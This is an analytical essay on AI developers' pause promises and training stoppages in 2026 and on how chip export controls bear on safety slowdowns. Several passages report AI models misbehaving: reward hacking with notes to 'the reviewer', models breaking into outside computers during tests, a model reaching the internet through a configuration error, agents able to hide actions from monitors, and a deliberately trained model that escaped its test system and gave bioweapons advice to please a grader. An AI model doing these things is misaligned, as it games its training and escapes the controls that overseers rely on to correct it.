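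At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Anthropic says its own policy helps to satisfy these commitments. The signatories also included Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, so on paper a Chinese developer had made the same promise as the American ones. But Zhipu didn't publish its thresholds by the February 2025 deadline, and without them nobody can say when it would have to stop.

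### The significant-lead clause

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals don't.

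Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it is ahead:

1. Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model. In February this meant one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.
2. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.
3. It must then have a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it does.
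4. The obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The second promise applies when every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its own model is safe. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions and to delay until it can. Together, the two promises cover three of four possible situations.

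| | All close rivals are careful | At least one close rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Delay if needed (no rival is close) | Delay if needed (no rival is close) |
| Rivals are close | Delay if needed to match them | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's rewritten policy turns the central premise of the argument for a lead into a company rule. Anthropic will use some of its lead for safety if it is far enough ahead, but may not if a careless rival is close. The promise covers delaying training as well as release, so it would affect the true lead.

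Anthropic said it made the change because the total danger depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is stronger when a pause would be long or rivals are close. It doesn't explain why a company couldn't promise even a short delay in every case, since a few weeks would hardly end its safety research.

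Anthropic's clause on delaying requires a lead over every competitor, American or Chinese. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so if a few months counts as "soon", the clause will rarely apply, however far behind China is. Even if chip export controls kept Moonshot and DeepSeek two years behind, Anthropic would have no duty to delay while OpenAI was close.

Under the clause, the obligation to delay also ends before the whole lead is used up. If Anthropic were 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and considered eight weeks significant, it could wait four weeks before the obligation ended. The policy gives no number for a significant lead, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its best judgment about what rivals have.

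### The dispute over the rewrite

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change and took significant responsibility for it. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

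A critic replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if Anthropic's promise to pause had always depended on rivals, the company could have said so directly, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The critic has the stronger argument. Anthropic may have kept a right to change its mind, but it had told a government that the pause was unilateral and perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

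Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the rewrite among his complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objected that the company had written a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz says the company wrote this framework to comply with California's safety law. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both of these protect the American lead without giving up any of it.

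Calvin's list also quotes Anthropic as saying "you can't do safety from second place". OpenAI's charter contains a similar idea, that the company has to be at the cutting edge to be effective. A company that believes this has a safety reason as well as a commercial one for keeping its lead, and will probably want a large lead before slowing down.

Although version 3.0 promises less about stopping than earlier versions did, it requires Anthropic to tell the public more about the dangers of its models. The company must publish a report on their risks every three to six months and say when it considers a model dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' models to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve.

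### Later changes

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without changing the lead clause. In April it added that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances. The July text goes slightly further, saying that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the clause doesn't cover.

The July revision also changed what counts as a highly capable model. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. For example, if AI doubled the speed of research while other sources of progress halved, the pace would stay the same and the clause wouldn't apply. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and says the threshold has been hard to define. Under this definition, Anthropic could have a very powerful automated researcher and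 a long lead without having promised to delay.

In November Amodei made a simpler promise. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise doesn't depend on a lead over China, but outsiders can't check what he believes. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would realise that safe AI was impossible and then stop. In the same essay, Amodei announced a six-week training delay, which was also voluntary. He said it was not a response to any incident, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

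In October, Anthropic said it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework may include further written commitments on pausing.

### Which promises came due

The table leaves out the 2023 letter because no company agreed to it.

| Promise | Did it come due? | Result |
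|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop competing with a safer project (2018) | Not in OpenAI's judgment | Absent from its 2026 principles |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its compute for alignment (2023) | Yes, without any condition | Broken, according to press reports |
| OpenAI: safeguards before releasing a highly capable model (2023, revised 2025) | Yes, in 2025 | Kept, by its own account |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards (2023) | Yes, in 2025 | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the standard |
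| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 (2023) | Yes, in 2025 | Dropped two months earlier |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Not in Anthropic's judgment | Rewritten in 2026 |
| Anthropic: delay while well ahead (2026) | Not as far as anyone outside knows | Still in force |
| Google: hold back or take other measures if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | Partly; one model reached a warning level | More tests and safeguards, no known pause |
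| Seoul: don't build a model with intolerable risk (2024) | No company has said so | Unused |

The promises that companies kept required safeguards they already had ready or could add quickly. None required a company to stop training. A pause commitment may still work without ever causing a pause, because a company that will have to pause without safeguards has a reason to build them in time. Anthropic considers this pressure one of the successes of its policy.

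Anthropic's original promise to pause is the hardest to classify. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before rewriting it, the company said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. One could argue that the promise already required a pause and that Anthropic rewrote it to avoid one.

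Anthropic probably did not escape a pause that was due in February, but it removed one that was likely to come due later. A model over that threshold needed only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic said it had, and a written case that the model wouldn't pursue harmful aims of its own. Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have been much harder to meet because it required protection against theft by foreign governments. In version 3.0, Anthropic was still planning ambitious research projects to reach that level of security.

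Anthropic could do the same with the lead clause. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public might not learn that the promise had been dropped until it no longer applied.

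## The training pauses and withheld models of 2026

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never paused any of its AI development over safety before the summer of 2026. By December, OpenAI had interrupted training twice, Anthropic had postponed training its next model, and both companies had withheld finished models from the public. Most of these stoppages lasted days or weeks and covered only part of a company's work, but they are the best evidence so far of how companies with a lead over China respond when their own models alarm them.

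### Anthropic's spring repairs

In early April, Anthropic said it would not release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Anthropic gave selected partners access instead. It delayed the release but kept developing more capable models. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and gave some partners Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards.

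Anthropic also slowed some of its training that spring, though it publicised this much less. The changes affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores. A practice task and its scoring program are together called an environment. If the scoring is faulty, a model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes two such cases. In February the company's researchers noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They threw away three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. By spring the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it banned changes to the environments used for its main models for about a month,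 and its staff found faults in more than a tenth of those environments.

At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from training to safeguards. It stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set conditions before going back to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic made these changes before the attack on Hugging Face, so a company will sometimes slow down without a public accident. But broken practice tasks also make a model worse at its job, so Anthropic would have had to repair many of them even if it cared only about sales.

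### OpenAI stops training in August

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a small stoppage. Employees were trying out a model built for very long tasks when it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI cut off their access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The attack on Hugging Face led to a much larger pause. OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. On the night of 6 August, its staff also concluded that they couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development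 until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experiments. The hold on the largest run lasted three weeks if it began with the finding about Astra, or about five and a half weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

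Smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued throughout. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than a month after the finding. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners got Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI regards selling cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it could still make money from these abilities while restricting them to chosen customers.

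The slowdown on Astra is the closest any company is known to have come to stopping development because of a written promise. OpenAI had promised to have safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, and it slowed down when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. But OpenAI itself set the test and decided when Astra had passed, and it was already rewriting the framework.

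### Two pauses in the same weeks

Anthropic sounded more relaxed than OpenAI, saying on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging and noted that this reversed their usual roles.

Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some training too, after its models broke into real computer systems during tests run by outsiders. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had restarted, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review.

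So part of Anthropic's training was probably on hold when the company said no pause was needed. It may have meant only that it didn't need to stop everything. The post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than the pause in testing. It also says that releasing another model, Fable 5.1, at the start of September was not a contradiction, because Anthropic had probably finished training it some time before.

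The two companies had no known agreement to stop together. But because both lost time in August, each lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone.

### September

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, 23 days after restarting its largest run. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

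OpenAI ended this pause after 11 days, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders may have thought the pause was still in effect.

During the same pause, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

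The next table lists the main stoppages. The companies were ahead of China throughout, by roughly half a year or more on most estimates, so the fifth column shows only whether they were clearly ahead of American rivals.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Trigger | Ahead of US rivals? | What continued | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Public release of Mythos Preview | About two months, until Fable 5 | Hacking ability | Probably | Training of later models; partners' access | OpenAI later restricted Astra's hacking abilities |
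| Anthropic, April | Changes to RL environments | About a month | Faulty environments | Probably | Repairs and safety work | No known response |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Unclear | Smaller runs, other research, products | Anthropic paused some RL |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Probably three to five and a half weeks | The same | Unclear | The same | The same |
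| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments; outside hacking tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Break-ins during tests | Unclear | Other RL; release of Fable 5.1 | OpenAI was pausing too |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Unclear | Security tests | No known matching pause |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour | Unclear | Training, from 1 October | Google released new models from mid-October |
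| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining | None, according to Anthropic | Not clearly | Other research, with a 14-day wait for new models | Google released new models |

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so this delayed training itself. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic would wait longer if its progress on safety and security by January wasn't good enough.

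The delay was "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The word "primarily" leaves room for other reasons, such as a late data centre or an unfinished design, which could also hold up pretraining. Outsiders can't rule these out because they never saw the original plan.

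Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists what else the company had changed:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, which made some launches late.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months. More than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities.
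- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

It also delayed giving its own staff full access to one frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. This may slow research more than the delay to public releases does, since employees use the newest models to build the next ones.

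The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. Global News attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. If Anthropic trains two such models a year, the waits will keep new models out of capability research for four weeks of that year. Its researchers can use the older models in the meantime, so they will lose less than four weeks of progress.

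The six-week delay also sets Anthropic back less than its length suggests. Its researchers can keep improving existing models and finding better ways to train the next one, and the later run will benefit from what they learn. The delay leaves few chips idle, because pretraining takes only about 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis estimate that Qian cites.

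On the other hand, a week's pause now loses more progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. If all of that progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about as much as it would have lost in a 12-week halt a year earlier.

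According to Constantin, Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This is probably the threshold in its rewritten pause promise, which requires it to delay if necessary when it has a model that meets the threshold and a significant lead over every competitor. If so, Anthropic had met one of the two conditions for a compulsory delay. But Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and he may not consider a gap of a few months between American companies a significant lead.

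### Google's new models and Anthropic's shares

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement.

These releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they don't show that Google refused to match it. But if Google is as advanced as Anthropic and continues development, the delay won't slow frontier progress at all. No American rival is known to have delayed its own pretraining in response.

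Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. The company had listed them on 19 November at $83 each, raising a record $81 billion, and the price had dipped below $83 the following week. One day's rise can have many causes and doesn't mean that investors liked the delay. But companies that fear their share price will collapse if they slow down now have one example in which it didn't.

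The money also made waiting easier, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can go six weeks without a new model more comfortably than one that needs its next launch to pay its bills. Chip export controls do little to create this financial advantage, which is different from a lead over China.

### Whether the lead or the incidents caused the pauses

The American lead over China was fairly steady during 2026, so it can't explain why most of the stoppages came after July. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their training after learning that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Confidence in the lead was also low at that point, because Moonshot had just released Kimi K3. Companies that were careful only when they felt safely ahead would have been unlikely to stop in July and August.

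OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Altman similarly said that no single event had decided the pause, and that researchers had gradually found various degrees of misalignment as models improved faster than expected, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Even on this account, OpenAI stopped because of danger. In their August statements, neither Altman nor the company mentioned being ahead of anyone. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

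Pressure from employees may have mattered as well. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if the company had not paused. Several senior people had recently left, including its head of safety systems. A company loses capability when good researchers leave, so slowing down for two weeks may have protected OpenAI's position.

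The lead could still have made the pauses easier. A two-week pause uses up about 7 per cent of a seven-month lead but half of a one-month lead. If China had been only a month behind, OpenAI might have tried to repair its systems while training continued. Nobody knows, because no leading American company has had to decide whether to pause with so small a lead.

The pauses weaken one version of the argument for a lead, that a company in a close race can't stop at all. OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors preparing to sell shares to the public, and each stopped some training without any known promise that the other would do the same. The present lead was evidently enough for a stoppage of a few weeks after a frightening accident. Neither company has tried anything near the extra year or two that Amodei wants, which would depend much more on the size of the lead.

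The November delay is harder to explain by accidents alone. The July incidents probably influenced it, since Anthropic wrote in August that they had made better cyber defences even more urgent than it had thought. But Anthropic had restarted most of its training by August, and nothing forced it to delay its next model in November.

This is therefore the best case of 2026 for the view that a leader will use some of its lead for safety, though it includes no statement that Anthropic could wait because it was ahead. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei argues the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. But when Amodei discussed his own company's delay, he mentioned the small gaps between competitors to emphasise how much Anthropic was giving up.

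### What sceptics say

Some critics suspect that the pauses are mainly publicity. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is, and both companies were trying to attract investors. In June Anthropic had argued that the industry needed a way to pause, but that Anthropic couldn't stop alone because less careful companies would carry on. The post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* reports that many readers took this for lip service. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) also criticizes the company for offering research on how to verify a pause when the hard part is getting rivals to commit to one.

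Anthropic's decision to delay alone five months later partly answers this. It also seems to have said little about its April freeze until the end of August, and a company looking for attention would have announced it sooner. A desire for publicity may better explain how the companies describe their pauses than why they paused.

A second suspicion is that the products weren't ready. This fits GPT-6.1 Astra well. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back, since customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make some of the repairs to its training tasks. The explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well, because the next model didn't exist yet and so there was no faulty product to fix. If Anthropic had cared only about finishing sooner, it could have started pretraining while the security work went on.

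Le Pogam directed his charge of regulatory capture at the law that Amodei proposed in the same essay. The charge is a weak objection to the delay itself, which restricts only Anthropic and gives its competitors six weeks. But the delay could make Amodei more persuasive in Congress, and he openly presented his company's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in the principles he wants in law.

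Another objection, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) raised in September, is that neither company has really stopped. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks this misses the purpose of pacing, which she sees as companies taking as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. By her test, a two-week pause could be enough and a six-month pause could be too short. But the company decides what is enough, and Freedman expects market pressure to affect that decision.

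### How the companies used the time

Much of it went to safety work, as far as outsiders can tell. In August OpenAI separated its riskier experiments more strictly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring to all RL training and evaluation where models as capable as its best public one could use tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the run.

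OpenAI already had some of the necessary tools before the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company hadn't used them on that test because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI therefore spent part of the pause applying precautions it could have taken earlier.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring keeps using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. Even if the company monitored everything it did, this would shorten a lead by less than a month under the rough rule for converting compute into months. OpenAI also spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

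The August work wasn't enough, since a model reached the internet again in September. OpenAI's tests during the second pause found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. The company found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The second pause was clearly useful, but the flaws it uncovered were already there when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August.

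Outsiders have checked only some of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

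Anthropic's spring effort had a similar gap. Its staff reduced the number of accounts that could reach model weights, blocked outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and tightened the isolated systems its models work in. But they paid too little attention to tests run by other organisations, where the break-ins disclosed in July took place. The company has since built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

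Anthropic also ran an experiment that bears on whether researchers would learn anything from extra time. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test system and attack other computers. It would also give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This supports Amodei's claim that researchers can now learn about dangerous behaviour from the models they have, and it gives companies a specific reason to check their training tasks before a large run.

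Less is known about what the November delay is achieving. Anthropic has described new, highly restricted computing clusters that should make its model designs harder to steal. The figure of 18,000 security issues is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, and Anthropic presumably found many of them before November. The company will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

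## What the answer means for chip export controls

American companies were able to pause in 2026 with the lead they already had. Tighter chip controls might add months to that lead, but whether the extra time made anyone safer would depend largely on how much of it Americans used to slow down.

### The break-even share

A simple formula gives the benefit of controls through slowdowns:

reduction in risk = *L* × *s* × *r* − *H*

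- *L* is the number of months that controls add to the American lead.
- *s* is the share of those added months that Americans spend on safety slowdowns.
- *r* is how far each month spent reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points.
- *H* is how much risk the controls add, also in percentage points, by making China more hostile or an agreement less likely.

For illustration only, and not as estimates, suppose that *L* is ten months, that each month of slowdown removes one percentage point of risk, and that the controls add two points. Ten months is near the low end of the gain Anthropic hopes for, since it expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028 if policy stays loose and 12 to 24 months behind if it tightens. The controls would add two points of risk if, for example, an agreement with China would cut the risk by 40 points and the controls lowered the chance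 of an agreement from 15 to 10 per cent.

If Americans use a tenth of the added lead to slow down, they slow down for one month and remove one point of risk, but the controls have added two points, so overall risk rises by one. If they use half, they slow down for five months and remove five points, so overall risk falls by three. The break-even share is *H*/(*L* × *r*), or 20 per cent.

The next table gives the break-even share for other values, still assuming that a month of slowdown removes one point.

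| Months of lead added | Controls add 0.5 points of risk | Controls add 2 points | Controls add 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |

The most realistic estimate may be that chip controls alone would add about five months to the present lead. The rough rule for converting compute into months gives this figure if China has only its own chips. The rest of the gain would have to come from stopping distillation or from AI-assisted research. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that controls alone will largely fail to give the United States more time, and that smuggling is only one reason.

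The value of a month is even less certain. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75 per cent if hardly anyone makes an effort. Spread over ten years, the difference is just under 0.6 percentage points a month, which would raise the break-even share in the first example to about 35 per cent. But the two cases differ in political will as well as in time, and the first months of extra work probably remove more risk than the last.

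The share *s* is the extra time Americans spend slowing down because of the controls, divided by the lead the controls add. Suppose the controls lengthen the lead from seven months to 17. If Americans would stop for six weeks after an accident with either lead, *s* is zero. If nobody would dare to slow down with a seven-month lead but everyone would accept a one-year delay with a 17-month lead, the ten added months lead to 12 months of delay, and *s* is 120 per cent.

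### Who would spend the added months

Amodei thinks export controls let the US slow down without falling behind, so he must expect Americans to use a good part of the lead. In November he also asked Congress to make companies wait between models. In its May paper, Anthropic had asked for tighter controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, none of which would make an American company wait. Its Senate testimony was also about staying ahead. Chhabra criticised the Biden administration for doing too little, too slowly, to maintain and extend the American lead.

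If Qian is right that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, *s* will be low. The campaign for controls could even worsen the anxiety about China that she blames for this, lowering *s* even as *L* rises. To persuade Congress to give up chip sales, supporters have to stress how terrible it would be if China caught up, and a senator who believes them will be reluctant to let the lead shrink for any reason.

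*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh on the AI Futures Project's blog, describes a plan called "burn the lead". In this plan, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it up on alignment research, much of it done by AI systems. The government also sabotages Chinese projects that won't cooperate. Marsh thinks it more likely that companies will race with little government involvement. If so, the leading company will mostly use the months added by export controls for whatever it wants.

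Parrack thinks the United States can already slow down, without waiting for a longer lead, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for using AI in its economy and armed forces. Lawfare also published an argument that it is a fallacy to think America must avoid regulating AI because China won't regulate it.

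But the 9 to 1 ratio that Parrack relies on is partly a result of the controls, and he considers the objection that they might fail while the US is slowing down. So his argument is a good reason to keep the current controls but a weak reason to tighten them first.

### What controls do to the chance of an agreement

Some people think a deal with China matters more than any lead, but they disagree about whether export controls make a deal more likely. When Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler asked whether this might be good for humanity, while admitting little confidence in the idea. The user argued that if superintelligence could be close, the world needs a mutual pause, and that hostile measures over chips destroy the trust a pause requires.

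The same user makes a stronger point in a later post. China's official history dwells on a century of humiliation by technologically superior powers, so its leaders are unlikely to sign a deal that keeps Chinese AI permanently weaker. Any agreement would probably have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The United States would then have to let China catch up, and it would be harder to get Washington to accept losing a 17-month lead than a seven-month one. The user suggests that this may be why the nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviets had more or less caught up. The SALT agreement of 1972 fits this explanation, but the test ban of 1963 doesn't, since American officials supported it partly to preserve their advantage.

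*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a different worry, that talk of a race may make China feel compelled to try to beat America to superintelligence, which it is not obviously trying to do now. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more broadly that when nations race for advantage, all of them become more vulnerable. If talk of a race does push China to compete, some of the harm from export controls comes from how politicians justify them, and a government could reduce that harm by explaining the controls differently.

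Controls can also make an agreement more likely, because they give the US something to trade. Anthropic thinks talks on safety have the best prospects when the US is far ahead. Marsh thinks the effect depends on which side is reluctant. If the US wants a deal and China is stalling, a stronger US position may persuade China to negotiate. If both want a deal about equally, making the race safer for the US could convince it that it doesn't need one. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether chip controls are good or bad.

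Export controls are useful as leverage, though, only if the US government would lift them in return for an agreement. If it never seeks one, using the controls this way only adds to the rivalry. The Trump administration loosened the H200 restrictions in return for a share of the revenue, without announcing any Chinese promise on safety. Easing controls in the hope of a pause is also risky. It is unlikely to make a president want a pause, and if no agreement follows, China will have more chips and need less time to catch up with the US.

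### Reasons that don't depend on a slowdown

Export controls could be worth having even if nobody ever slowed down, partly because they delay dangerous models from less careful developers. Anthropic cites a government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can also remove its safeguards.

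Defenders can use such a delay even if AI companies don't pause training. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But at the catch-up rate MIRI estimates, halving a Chinese company's compute delays it by only two or three months.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose export many governments already work together to restrict. They argue that controls on compute substantially limit what rogue actors can do. This argument supports keeping large numbers of chips away from terrorists and criminals, which is a different aim from slowing down Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba.

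Military advantage is the reason for export controls that appeals most in Washington. According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Fewer chips would limit both how much AI they could run and how capable it was. People who support controls for this reason may well oppose a slowdown, since slowing down would shrink the US lead.

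Controls might also reduce the number of countries that need to sign an agreement, since only those able to make or buy enough chips to train a frontier model would have to. Inspectors would then have fewer data centres to watch. However, Marsh points out that chip controls encourage smuggling and push China to build its own supply chain, and both make it harder to know who has which chips. He is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, though he worries that in the long run they could speed up China's efforts to make its own.

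These benefits lower the break-even share. If they remove one point of risk in the first example, Americans have to use only 10 per cent of the added lead to slow down for controls to be worthwhile. If they remove two points, controls break even with no slowdown. If someone expects Americans to use half the added lead to slow down, and puts the other benefits at one point, five of the six points of benefit come from the slowdown. Most of that person's safety case for controls then depends on a prediction about how Americans will behave.

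### Tying the lead to a duty

Congress could make the prediction less important by passing one law that both tightens chip export controls and requires AI companies to slow down. For example, the law could require companies to delay training by half of any lead beyond six months. If the lead grew from six months to 16, they would have to wait five months, which would leave them 11 months ahead if China didn't slow down too. The required delay would shrink as the lead shrank, and companies would never have to give up the last six months of their lead.

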